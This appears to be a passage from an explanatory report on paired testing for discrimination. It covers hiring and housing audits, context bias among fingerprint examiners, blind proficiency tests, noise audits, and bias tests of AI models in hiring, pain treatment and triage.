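false discovery rate ≈ (fair share × number of firms × threshold) / number of firms flagged

Suppose 20 of 108 firms have p-values below 0.01. If all 108 were fair, about one would fall below that threshold by chance, so the estimated false discovery rate is 1.08 / 20, or 5.4 per cent. If only half the firms are fair, the rate halves to 2.7 per cent. Doubling the number of firms with p-values above 0.5 gives a rough, slightly high estimate of the number of fair firms, because fair firms' p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 while those of discriminating firms bunch near 0.

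Gender gaps varied more between firms than racial gaps did, yet at the same 5 per cent rate the researchers could flag only one firm for discriminating against men and none for discriminating against women. One reason is that they estimated that fewer firms discriminate by gender at all than by race, so a suspicious gender gap at any given firm was more likely to be due to chance.

A firm's absence from the list does not show that it treats applicants equally. The data were compatible with none of the 108 firms favouring Black names, and with most of them slightly favouring white names. The 5 per cent applies to the list as a whole, so the firm with the strongest evidence against it is less likely to have been listed wrongly than the one that only just qualified.

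Discrimination at the 23 flagged firms appears to have been widespread rather than confined to a few very biased branches. By comparing results within and between jobs, Kline and colleagues estimated that discrimination against Black names occurred in at least 20 per cent of these firms' jobs, compared with at least 7 per cent in the whole experiment. For a typical firm on the list, that means discrimination in at least 25 counties. American regulators look for such patterns when they investigate "systemic" discrimination. The 23 firms, about a fifth of those tested, accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the contacts that Black applicants lost, so investigating them would cover a large part of the problem.

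The experiment measures disparate treatment, so changes to the rules on disparate impact don't directly affect it. But Kline and colleagues doubt that the statistics alone would win a lawsuit, and see them mainly as a way to decide where to look for further evidence. They are equally cautious about a firm using a result that shows no bias in its defence, since the firm may discriminate only at the interview, or only against applicants who are better or worse qualified than the fictitious ones.

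### How many applications it takes to accuse one employer

Pooling results from 125 jobs helps only when testing a large firm. A regulator investigating a complaint about a single vacancy must rely on the few applications that one employer can plausibly receive. *Reasonable Doubt* (Kline and Walters, 2020) calculates how much those few applications can show about whether the employer discriminates.

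Callbacks can be modelled as independent events whose probability depends on the job and the applicant's race. An employer discriminates if the probabilities for the two races differ at the same job. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white-sounding names and two with Black-sounding names, and calls two of the four applicants. If the employer ignores race, all six possible pairs are equally likely, so it will call only the two white applicants one time in six. That is far too often for the pattern to justify an accusation. With five applications from each group and five callbacks, there are 252 possible sets, and an employer that ignores race would call all five white applicants and no one else 0.4 per cent of the time.

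Results from other employers can strengthen the case. Suppose 600 employers each call two of their four applicants. Even if all 600 were fair, about 100 would call both white applicants and neither Black one. If 250 do so, chance can explain only about 100 of them, so at least 60 per cent of the 250 must be discriminating. Kline and Walters use this kind of indirect evidence, with a more refined calculation, to reinterpret three earlier experiments: Bertrand and Mullainathan's, an American one that John Nunley and colleagues published in 2015, and a Mexican one on gender from 2014.

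| Experiment | Jobs that called | Share discriminating |
|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | both white applicants, neither Black one | at least 72% |
| Nunley and colleagues | both white applicants, neither Black one | at least 85% |
| Mexican experiment | four women, no men | at least 97% |
| Mexican experiment | four men, no women | at least 88% |

An 85 per cent probability of discrimination is strong grounds for an investigation, but up to one in seven employers accused on that evidence could be innocent. Kline and Walters therefore used Nunley's data to simulate larger tests. They estimated that employers discriminated by race for 17 per cent of the jobs. With ten applications per job, a regulator could detect 7 to 10 per cent of these jobs while wrongly flagging fewer than 0.2 per cent of the others.

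In a sample of 1,000 jobs, employers would discriminate in 170. The regulator would send 10,000 applications, correctly flag between 12 and 17 jobs, and wrongly flag one or two. More than 150 cases of discrimination would go undetected, largely because most applications get no reply, and an employer who calls nobody back provides no evidence either way. A rule this strict is good for choosing a few cases that are very likely to hold up, but it gives no assurance that the other employers don't discriminate.

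Sending many more applications wouldn't solve the problem, because receiving so many similar applicants would change how the employer behaves. The calculation also assumes that one callback doesn't affect the next. An employer who calls the first suitable applicant and then stops reading would break that assumption, and could look biased just because the white-named application arrived first, which is another reason to randomise the order.

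### The Heckman–Siegelman objection

Heckman and Siegelman raised a more fundamental criticism in 1993, which applies even if the applications are perfectly matched and there are enough of them. In 2012, Neumark complained that researchers had ignored it since.

An application shows only part of what makes someone productive. Call the part it shows visible quality and the rest, such as reliability, unseen quality. The employer wants people whose total quality clears a bar. Suppose that two groups have the same average unseen quality but that it varies more in one group, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. If unseen quality follows a normal distribution, the shares who clear the bar are:

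| | Unseen quality has a spread of 1 | Unseen quality has a spread of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bar one unit above visible quality** | 16% | 31% |
| **Bar one unit below visible quality** | 84% | 69% |

In the top row, the applications are weak, so applicants meet the employer's standard only if their unseen quality is unusually good. This is more common in the group with the wider spread. In the bottom row, the applications are strong, so applicants fall short only if their unseen quality is unusually bad, which is also more common in that group. An employer who knows both spreads and picks the applicants most likely to meet the standard will favour the second group, which has the wider spread, when the test uses weak applications and the first group when it uses strong ones. This happens even though the employer applies the same standard to everyone and believes the two groups are equally good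 on average.

A researcher who used CVs of a single standard throughout the study could therefore report discrimination against either group. The difference in spread could also offset real discrimination and hide it.

How serious this objection is depends on what the researcher claims. Random assignment still guarantees that the name caused the difference in callbacks. An employer who calls fewer people from one group because of a belief about how much its members vary has let group membership change the decision, which is bias in the sense used here. Neumark makes a similar point about relying on beliefs about group averages, which American employers are not allowed to do either. But the objection means that a gap in callbacks cannot establish that employers rate the group lower, an inference readers make almost automatically. It also means that a gap measured with mediocre CVs may shrink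 or reverse for excellent ones.

It isn't clear whether unseen quality varies more among Black workers or white workers, if either. An influential 1977 paper suggested that it might vary more among Black workers. Neumark's earlier research found no evidence that employers were better informed about white workers, though the estimates were imprecise.

### Neumark's correction

Neumark proposed a way to separate the two explanations. The tester has to vary the quality of the applications within the study, using details that affect hiring, such as experience or qualifications. The tester can then measure how strongly each group's callback rate responds to quality, and infer the spread from that response.

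In the model, the chance that an applicant clears the bar is

Φ((visible quality − bar − penalty) / spread)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. The penalty is the amount by which employers mark down the group, and it is zero for the majority. A wide spread makes the whole expression less sensitive to visible quality.

Suppose the tester in the table above sent both weak and strong applications. For the first group, callbacks rise from 16 to 84 per cent, which on the normal curve is a move from −1 to +1, or two standard deviations. For the second group, they rise from 31 to 69 per cent, a move from −0.5 to +0.5, or one standard deviation. The same improvement in the CV had half the effect on the second group, so that group's spread must be twice as large. Multiplying its values by two gives −1 and +1, the same as the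 first group's, so the penalty is zero.

Now suppose employers do mark the second group down by half a unit. Its callback rates become 23 per cent for weak applications and 60 per cent for strong ones. A tester who sent only weak applications would compare 23 per cent with the first group's 16 and wrongly conclude that employers preferred the second group. A tester who sent both kinds would again find that the second group's two rates are one standard deviation apart, at −0.75 and +0.25. Doubling these gives −1.5 and +0.5, each below the first group's −1 and +1 by half a unit, the size of the penalty.

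The method assumes that employers judge applicants against a threshold, that unseen quality follows the assumed distribution, and that employers value the details the tester varies equally for both groups. The third assumption is the most doubtful. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that better résumés increased callbacks more for white names than for Black ones. The correction attributes this to greater variation in unseen quality among Black applicants. But the same pattern would appear if employers stopped reading at a Black name or gave Black applicants less credit for the same certificate, and either would itself be discrimination. If a study varies several details, the tester can check whether each implies the same ratio between the two groups' variation in unseen quality. Different ratios suggest that the assumption has failed, although the check would miss a bias that discounted every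 qualification by the same proportion.

The correction increased the estimated discrimination in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, found that ten of more than 80 field experiments since 2000 had the data the method needs. The estimates from the housing studies were robust to the correction. In about half of the labour market estimates, discrimination fell to near zero, ceased to be statistically significant or changed sign. Some of that is probably loss of precision, because the method estimates the spread as well as the penalty from the same data, and an estimate that is no longer significant hasn't been shown to be zero. The results are still a reason to be wary of any hiring study that used a single standard of CV.

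Testers should send applications of at least two clearly different levels of quality, assign the level at random, and report the gap between groups at each level. Readers who reject Neumark's assumptions can then check whether the gap changes direction.

### Deception and other people's time

Employers and agents in these experiments don't know they are taking part, and the test wouldn't work if they did. American research rules allow an ethics board to waive consent when the risk to participants is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. Defenders of the method usually argue that the employer has publicly invited applications, that the law already requires equal treatment, and that researchers can't determine from records of real decisions whether employers discriminate.

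Paired tests burden people who have done nothing wrong as well as those who have. In the experiment on 108 firms, recruiters tried to contact about 20,000 fictitious applicants, or 24 per cent of the total. At five minutes each, that is nearly 1,700 hours of work, or about 15 hours per firm. Companies of that size will hardly notice, but a landlord with one flat who sets aside an evening for a fictitious tenant might. Real applicants can also lose out if a fictitious one takes a viewing slot or a place on a shortlist.

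Testers can reduce the harm by calculating the sample size beforehand and sending no more than they need, declining invitations the same day, and not returning repeatedly to very small businesses. In published results they should leave out the names of individual recruiters, who may have been following instructions. Kline and colleagues mention that results about firms could be given to the firms privately, passed to regulators or made public. The case for naming a firm publicly is stronger when the evidence covers dozens of branches than when it consists of one pair.

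In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester to sue a landlord for lying about whether a flat was available, even though the tester did not intend to rent it, because the Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information. Whether testers can sue in employment cases is less settled. Neumark states that American courts let testing organisations bring claims, but Kline and colleagues, writing ten years later, describe the organisations' legal standing as unresolved.

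### Who pays for housing tests

HUD pays for the national housing studies, but local non-profit groups do most of the testing that leads to complaints, and they rely heavily on federal grants. The main source of these grants is the Fair Housing Initiatives Program, which Congress authorised as a pilot in 1987 and made permanent in 1992. Its Private Enforcement Initiative pays for investigations, including paired tests. This branch has received 62 per cent of the programme's money on average, according to a complaint cited by a federal judge (Joun (2026), in *Memorandum of Decision*). Lawyers for the groups said HUD typically made more than 100 grants of $75,000 to $425,000 (Raymond (2026), in *US judge blocks Trump overhaul of funding for fair housing groups*).

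In July 2026 HUD announced that none of its $56 million appropriation for 2025 would go to private enforcement. It planned to spend $10 million on state and local agencies and $46 million on about five large awards, including one of $25 million intended for a law school. HUD called this modernisation and said it would broaden participation. The rules effectively required applicants for the large awards to have an annual budget of at least $5 million, while most fair housing groups have between $400,000 and $2 million.

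On 26 August 2026 Joun blocked the plan. He found that HUD had probably broken the law on how agencies make decisions, because it had not explained the changes, had ignored the groups' reliance on the money, and had given reasons that did not match what the plan would do. The explanation HUD gave during the lawsuit came too late to count. Joun ordered HUD to distribute the 2025 money under the previous year's structure, according to Real Estate News' *Fair housing groups notch win in legal battle with HUD* (2026).

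The order is temporary and does not cover HUD's notices for 2026 funding, which the groups are also challenging. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Fair Housing Groups Nationwide Will Stay Open After Federal Court Ruling* (2026) counts it as the third time a court has stopped the administration from cutting the programme. In the first case, a court ordered HUD to restore cancelled grants in March 2025 but dissolved the order in April, according to Mealey's *1st Circuit Remands DOGE Fair Housing Grants Case Due To High Court* (2025).

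A gap of even a few months between grants can end a small organisation's testing. The Massachusetts Fair Housing Center, one of the two plaintiffs, has eight full-time staff and a budget of about $800,000, half of it from an enforcement grant that was due to expire at the end of August 2026. Its director told the court that without a new grant the center would have to lay off half its staff and stop taking clients.

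## Showing experts the same case twice without telling them

In a correspondence study, the two applications differ in wording, and the tester has to assume that they are equally strong. A test of fingerprint examiners can avoid this problem by giving an examiner two prints they compared years ago, with a different story about the case. One print comes from a crime scene and the other from a known person. The examiner decides that the same finger left both (an identification), that different fingers did (an exclusion), or that the prints are too poor to tell.

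The story has to be irrelevant to the comparison. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* gives a formal definition. Let E be what the examiner sees in the prints, H the hypothesis that they share a source and A the hypothesis that they don't. A piece of context C is irrelevant if

p(E | H, C) = p(E | H) and p(E | A, C) = p(E | A)

A confession is irrelevant by this definition, because it doesn't affect how the ridges would look under either hypothesis. The fact that a print came from a curved surface is relevant, because the curve may have distorted the print. Curley, Munro and colleagues argue in *Assessing cognitive bias in forensic decisions* that irrelevant context doesn't always lead to error. An examiner who relies on a confession may be right more often, but the court will then count the confession twice, once directly and once through a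 fingerprint match it mistakes for independent evidence.

The repeated case must look like ordinary work. Examiners who recognise it may repeat their old answer, and those who know they are being tested for bias will try harder to ignore the background story. Laboratories also tend to do better on announced tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1977 national study in which false matches and missed matches were both more frequent on disguised samples than on declared ones.

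Testers can still obtain consent by asking in advance. In the first study of this kind, examiners signed a form agreeing that they might be tested without their knowledge in the next 12 months. The tester and the laboratory should also agree beforehand what to do if a second look casts doubt on evidence from a real case.

### Five examiners and the Madrid print

The psychologist Itiel Dror ran that first study with two colleagues, one of them a fingerprint expert, David Charlton. Charlton was so sure examiners would stick to their answers that he urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*.

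In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) tested five fingerprint examiners with an average of 17 years' experience. For each one, the researchers retrieved a pair of prints that the examiner had identified as a definite match in 2000. Two other experts, who knew nothing of the study, confirmed all five matches. A colleague then asked each examiner to look at the pair, and said it was the one the FBI had wrongly matched after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, an error that led to the arrest of an innocent man. The examiners had unlimited time and were told to ignore the background.

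Only one of the five identified the prints again. Three now excluded the suspect, and one found too little information to decide.

Five is a very small sample. Dror and colleagues anticipated this objection, arguing that even if they had tested ten times as many examiners and none of the others had changed their answers, roughly a tenth would still have been susceptible. This assumes that the story caused all four changes, but Curley and colleagues point out that the study had no control group, so it can't show how many of the five would have changed their answers anyway.

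In a later study, *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues gave 72 examiners pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier, without telling them so and without any biasing story. The examiners changed 29 of 265 correct identifications, or 11 per cent, nine of them to exclusions. If each of Dror's five examiners had an 11 per cent chance of changing, four or more would change in about one in 1,500 such studies. Examiners in the later study changed 31 per cent of the identifications they had rated difficult, and at that rate four or more of Dror's five would change in about one study in 29. Ordinary inconsistency is therefore a poor explanation for Dror's result, although his examiners went five years between comparisons and the two studies used different prints.

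The study is good evidence that context can change an expert's answer. It gives little evidence of how often this happens in normal work, because few examiners ever hear that the match they are examining is a famous mistake.

### Six examiners and a control

Dror and Charlton's follow-up used milder stories. Six examiners each received eight pairs from their own past cases, four they had identified and four they had excluded. Half of the pairs came with no story, as a control. The other half came with a story that contradicted the earlier answer, such as that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The heads of the laboratories presented the work as an assessment project, so the examiners knew that someone would study their answers.

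| Earlier answer | Story | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | none | 1 of 12 |
| Identification | suggests exclusion | 4 of 12 |
| Exclusion | none | 1 of 12 |
| Exclusion | suggests identification | 0 of 12 |

When examiners saw the same case again, they changed 4 of 24 answers (17 per cent) after hearing of a confession or an alibi, and 2 of 24 (8 per cent) without that information. The estimated effect of the information is the difference, 2 answers in 24, or about 8 points. Accounts of this result often omit the second figure. For example, Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, report only the 17 per cent.

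Even that difference could easily be luck. If six changes fell at random among the 48 comparisons, there would be about a one-in-three chance of four or more landing in the half with stories. Three of the six changes also came from one examiner. Dror and Rosenthal (2008), in *Meta-Analytically Quantifying the Reliability and Biasability of Forensic Experts*, used six examiners' repeated cases to estimate inconsistency and bias separately, and concluded that experts are neither fully reliable nor unbiased. The counts above are stronger evidence of inconsistency than of bias.

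All four answers that changed with a story moved away from an identification, as in the Madrid test. No examiner made the error most likely to convict an innocent person, which is switching to an identification after reading a story that pointed to guilt. But twelve trials can't rule that error out, since seeing none is compatible with a true rate of up to about 22 per cent.

### Larger studies since

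Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 experts the same six comparisons. Sixteen also saw conclusions attributed to an internationally known examiner, 12 saw conclusions attributed to a competent one, and 15 saw none. Context again made the experts more cautious about declaring an identification.

The largest experiment took place during normal casework. When an examiner searches a fingerprint database, the computer returns a list of candidates with the most likely first. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, gave 23 examiners 3,680 such lists, for a total of 55,200 comparisons, and varied the true match's position. That position affected how often examiners missed the match. They were also more likely to make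 false identifications near the top of a list, even when the true match was further down. The computer's similarity scores had no such effect, according to Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*. This is much stronger evidence than the two small studies, and it includes false identifications, but it concerns the effect of a computer's ranking, which may differ from the effect of a confession.

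The evidence on case information is still mixed. In a review quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias. Curley and colleagues note that the same review found small samples, misapplied statistical tests and no information on how studies randomised. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) varied how much case information fingerprint examiners and students received, and found no effect from withholding it. OSAC, the American body that develops forensic standards, still lists the question as needing more research in *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025).

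### Mock cases with known answers

A blind proficiency test is a mock case with a known answer that enters a laboratory's normal workflow. Accredited laboratories must test their staff, but analysts usually know when they are taking a test, as the Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) pointed out when it extended its blind programme to DNA and fingerprints.

At the Houston lab, a separate quality team creates the test cases. It invents a suspect and an address, obtains a police case number and delivers the evidence to the police property room. A real officer agrees to be named on the request, and the team warns them that an analyst may call with questions. For fingerprint cases, staff press their own fingers onto a smooth surface and lift the marks with powder and tape. The local police database holds their prints under false names.

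Hundl and colleagues report the results from September 2015 to the end of 2018:

| Type of work | Mock cases completed | Spotted by analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicology | 381 | 13 |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 |
| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 |
| DNA, digital, audio and video | 30 | 0 |

The laboratory graded every one of these cases satisfactory. With no errors in n cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3 / n, which is 2.8 per cent for the 107 fingerprint comparisons. The grading was also lenient when a database search found no match, because the case still passed as long as the right person was not on the computer's list.

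CSAFE (2025), a research centre for forensic statistics, describes how the quality team put 376 prints into 144 mock cases over two years. According to CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2021), the examiners made no false identifications, and twice missed the right person when the computer had listed them. But when the right person's prints were in the database, only 41.7 per cent of searches returned a list with that person on it. The other searches gave the examiner no chance to make the match, and the laboratory could still grade those cases satisfactory. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that about 40 per cent of the comparisons with a definite right answer ended as inconclusive. An examiner who calls every hard case inconclusive will make few errors, so a laboratory should publish its rate of inconclusive answers as well as its error rate.

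Analysts spotted 51 of the 861 test cases, or 6 per cent. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat to be a police officer's. Another found fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. One examiner said a gun "smelled familiar" and correctly identified it as a test, although she had never handled that gun. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card for each correct detection and charges a dollar for a wrong one. The reward makes analysts more likely to report what they notice, but it also keeps them on the lookout for tests, a problem that can arise with AI models too. Testers should report the results with and without the spotted cases.

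Supplies for the fingerprint cases cost $20 in 2018, compared with $6,060 for purchased tests. The main cost is labour, which Hundl and colleagues estimate at no fewer than two full-time staff.

These tests measure error. To measure bias, a tester also has to vary a factor that might cause it, for example by sending copies of the same mock print to many examiners and having a randomly chosen group also read about a confession. The result may depend on the laboratory. At Houston, case managers act as intermediaries between the people who request tests and the analysts, an arrangement that *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls a precondition for blind testing. This also keeps some of the information that might bias analysts from reaching them, so good results there are weaker evidence about a laboratory where detectives call the examiner directly.

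### Noise audits

Houston also had second examiners recheck 40 firearms cases without seeing the first examiner's conclusion. The two examiners initially disagreed in eight of the 40. These cases are not in the table above because the second examiners knew they were doing a recheck.

Kahneman's noise audit, which his co-author Olivier Sibony describes in McKinsey Quarterly, extends this comparison to many judges. Ordinary records can't replace it, because they show each person deciding different cases. Houston's 17 fingerprint examiners found database matches for between 13.3 and 27.1 per cent of their prints in 2018, according to CSAFE (2020), but some may have received better prints than others.

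Suppose three assessors estimate the cost of repairing the same damaged car. Some months later they receive the file again, with the owner's details disguised so they don't recognise it. (An AI model can be rerun without disguising the file.) The garage's bill eventually comes to £2,000.

| | First estimate | Second estimate | Own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assessor 1** | £2,300 | £2,100 | £2,200 |
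| **Assessor 2** | £2,500 | £2,700 | £2,600 |
| **Assessor 3** | £3,100 | £2,900 | £3,000 |

Each assessor's estimates fall £100 either side of their own average, which measures inconsistency within one judge. The assessors' averages differ from the overall average of £2,600 by as much as £400, which measures disagreement between judges. The overall average is £600 above the bill, and this is the shared lean. Squaring the parts and averaging over the assessors gives the mean squared error:

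600² + (400² + 0² + 400²) / 3 + 100² = 476,667

The shared lean makes up three-quarters of the total, but nobody could calculate it without the bill. If the bill had been £2,600, the table would look the same and the lean would be zero. *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates the difference with shots at a target. Anyone can see the spread of the holes on a blank sheet, but they need the bull's-eye to see that the shots are off centre.

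An audit with several cases can break the disagreement down further. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* distinguishes level noise, where one judge's ratings are higher than another's on average, from pattern noise, where judges respond differently to particular cases. A car assessor who overestimates every car would add level noise, while one who overestimates only old cars would add pattern noise. Occasion noise is inconsistency within one judge.

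The fingerprint study by Ulery and colleagues was in effect a noise audit with known answers. When examiners had rated an identification difficult, they repeated it 69 per cent of the time, and another examiner agreed with it 55 per cent of the time. For easier pairs, the figures were 92 and 85 per cent. Much of the disagreement between examiners thus arose on prints where individual examiners were also inconsistent. Because the researchers knew which prints shared a source, they could also measure the direction of the errors. In the initial test, errors leaned heavily towards exclusion, with examiners wrongly excluding 7.5 per cent of the pairs from the same finger and wrongly identifying 0.1 per cent of the pairs from different fingers.

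Many decisions, such as the length of a prison sentence, have no agreed right answer, but a tester can still look for bias by varying one factor. With enough assessors, the tester could randomly give half of them the car's file under one owner's name and half the same file under another. If the average repair estimates differ by £200, and that is more than chance would explain, the name has biased the assessors, whatever the repair should cost. The test would not detect a £600 overestimate that occurred under both names.

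## Paired tests of AI models

If a language model starts each request afresh, a tester can repeat a pair within seconds, as often as the budget allows. Dror had to wait years before giving fingerprint examiners their old cases again, and he needed a cover story so they wouldn't recognise them. Testers also control everything a model reads, whereas a letting agent may have read thirty other letters that morning.

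Paired tests of AI models can be quick and cheap. Kline and colleagues sent their 83,643 job applications between 2019 and 2021. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, analysed 58,080 answers from AI models. They collected most of the answers in three days and paid $14.68 for those from commercial services.

Because repeat runs cost little, testers may be tempted to use fewer cases. Part of Young and Matthews' study used only six cases, each run several times. If the patient's identity makes no difference, each case is equally likely to lean either way, so all six will lean the same way 2 times in 64, or 3.1 per cent of the time. Rerunning the same six cases cannot provide stronger evidence than that about cases in general. The researchers therefore relied mainly on another 50 cases, written by a clinician.

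A model's answers also depend on the wording of the request, the settings and the exact version of the model, so testers have to record all of these.

### From base cases to saved outputs

The tester builds base cases and matched versions as for a human decision-maker, then checks that the model is actually making the judgement being tested. In Young and Matthews' pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models were supposed to assess the pain. Depending on the model, between 61 and 100 per cent of the answers repeated the patient's number. A copied number can't reveal a bias, so the researchers replaced the ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a leg.

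Next the tester fixes the instruction and the permitted answers. A program can easily score a yes, a no or a number, but a short answer may hide a bias that would appear in a longer one. The tester also fixes settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the seed, a number meant to fix the random draws. Using the same seed for both versions of a case can remove some random variation, but it made no noticeable difference in half of the configurations where Young and Matthews could set one.

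Several companies may offer the same model, and an intermediary may switch between them without telling the user. Young and Matthews tied each configuration to one provider and turned off automatic switching. Running the two versions close together in time is also sensible, so that an update halfway through affects both groups equally.

The program should save each complete response, along with the exact request, settings and time, before extracting the decision. If the extraction contains a mistake, the tester can then correct it without running the model again. The tester should also count failed requests separately. Young and Matthews got 70 unusable answers, mostly because a model had used its entire text limit on reasoning before it reached a decision. Dropping such answers would distort the comparison if they were more common for one group, but the researchers checked and found no sign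 that they were.

### Why the deployed configuration is the one to test

Young and Matthews ran the same model, Gemma 3 12B, on their own computer and through a commercial service. On the clinician's cases, the commercial copy recommended the high opioid dose about 24 percentage points more often, although the two copies rated the pain almost identically. The local copy stored the model's numbers at lower precision, but the software and prompt format also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. A hospital that tested only one copy would have a poor idea of how often the other recommends the high dose.

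The instructions in a prompt can matter just as much. *EQUITRIAGE* measured how often a model changed a patient's urgency level when the patient's sex and name changed. Asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step raised that rate from 12.0 to 57.5 per cent, and telling GPT-4.1-Nano to ignore demographics raised it from 9.9 to 38.1 per cent. These flip rates count changes in either direction, so part of each increase may be instability. Still, a tester who used a plain prompt would have missed both increases.

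How a model is used within a larger system can also change the result. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared having models decide cases directly with having them only extract the facts for a fixed program to decide. With the fixed program, the share of decisions that changed with an irrelevant detail fell from 5.5 per cent to zero for Kimi-K2.5 but rose from 3.7 to 6.2 per cent for GPT-5.2, possibly because GPT-5.2 extracted the facts inconsistently.

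Suppose a landlord's system invites everyone who scores at least 70 to a viewing, and the model gives Darnell one point less than Todd. The lost point makes no difference if the application would otherwise score 85, but Darnell misses the viewing if it would otherwise score exactly 70. A tester therefore needs the landlord's own instructions, settings, typical letters and cut-off, and should rerun the test whenever one of them changes. Providers can also update a hosted model without notice, which is a reason to repeat the test on a schedule.

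### Hiring results that point in opposite directions

Tamkin, Askell and colleagues set an early example for this work in 2023, when they varied people's demographic details across 70 kinds of decision. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models of that time.

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, a 2024 working paper by Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, used the résumés and interview recordings of 801 people who had applied to teach in a large Texas school district. The researchers made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, pronouns and other clues. The models read the résumé and a transcript of the interview, summarised the candidate and gave a hiring score from 1 to 5.

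All eight models came from 2024 or earlier. Across them, women scored moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates generally scored moderately higher than white ones. The racial gaps were smaller in the models from the French company Mistral.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models using invented candidates for 6,006 real entry-level vacancies in the United States. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the candidate's name, and decided whether to offer each candidate a telephone interview. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo, chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The net gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among human employers.

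None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, seven of them by enough to survive a correction for testing 14 models, and four showed no clear gap. These five models illustrate the range:

| Model | Released | Net gap in favour of white names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
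| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (no clear gap) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (no clear gap) |

The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while 10 of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

Gao and colleagues suggest that alignment training, in which developers teach a model which responses are desirable, reversed the bias. Developers may have overcorrected in 2024 before moving closer to neutrality. The data fit this account, but testing it directly would require comparing the same model before and after alignment training. The contrast between generations also relies on a single model from 2023, so it may reflect a quirk of that model.

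Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured women and minority candidates, the opposite of what Gao and colleagues found, although the two teams may have used different versions of the model. This makes it harder to explain the direction of bias by model generation alone. The direction may depend on something about the task.

Gaebler and colleagues tested several possible explanations on GPT-3.5. They reworded the prompt, left out the summary, removed the interview, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The general pattern persisted each time, so none of these features alone explains it. Neither study tested whether their results differ because of the type of job, the names, or the use of a score instead of a yes or no. A good way to find out would be to run both sets of applications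 with both sets of instructions on one version of one model.

Model size is a third possible explanation. The smaller Llama model had a large gap and the bigger one had almost none. But the two also came from different releases, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size. An employer choosing a model can't safely infer the direction of its bias from its age, maker or size.

### Pain treatment and emergency triage

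Young and Matthews checked AI models for a bias well documented among human clinicians, who give Black and Hispanic patients less pain treatment than white patients. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each case appeared with patients of four races and both sexes. One version stated the patient's race and sex, and another used a name instead. The researchers compared each of the other patients with the white man in the same case.

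None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the false discovery rate. On the clinician's 50 cases, the largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. For all but one of the 238 differences on those cases, the results ruled out a true gap of more than 0.25 points. This is good evidence that these configurations rated pain almost equally in these cases, which is a stronger finding than a lack of statistical significance.

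The evidence on opioids is weaker. With six cases, the researchers could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. With the 50 cases, they needed a margin of about 16 points to cover every difference in offers or high doses. The expert recommended offering an opioid in all 50 cases, and nine of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to the white man at least 95 per cent of the time. Cases with a less clear-cut answer might reveal a bias that these did not.

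A less strict correction, applied within each configuration, left six significant differences. All six favoured Black patients and appeared when the case stated the patient's race. For example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning offered Black men an opioid about 10 points more often than white men. The study was exploratory, and the researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the first results, so a new test would have to confirm this pattern.

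The results for emergency triage seem to differ. *EQUITRIAGE*, by the same two researchers, used 9,346 pairs based on real hospital records, with the patient's sex and first name changed. The models assigned each patient one of five urgency levels, and between 9.9 and 43.8 per cent of the pairs received different levels. The researchers also ran the pairs with name, age and sex removed. The net gaps below are calculated from the published flip rates and ratios. A positive gap means that the model rated the woman less urgent more often than the man.

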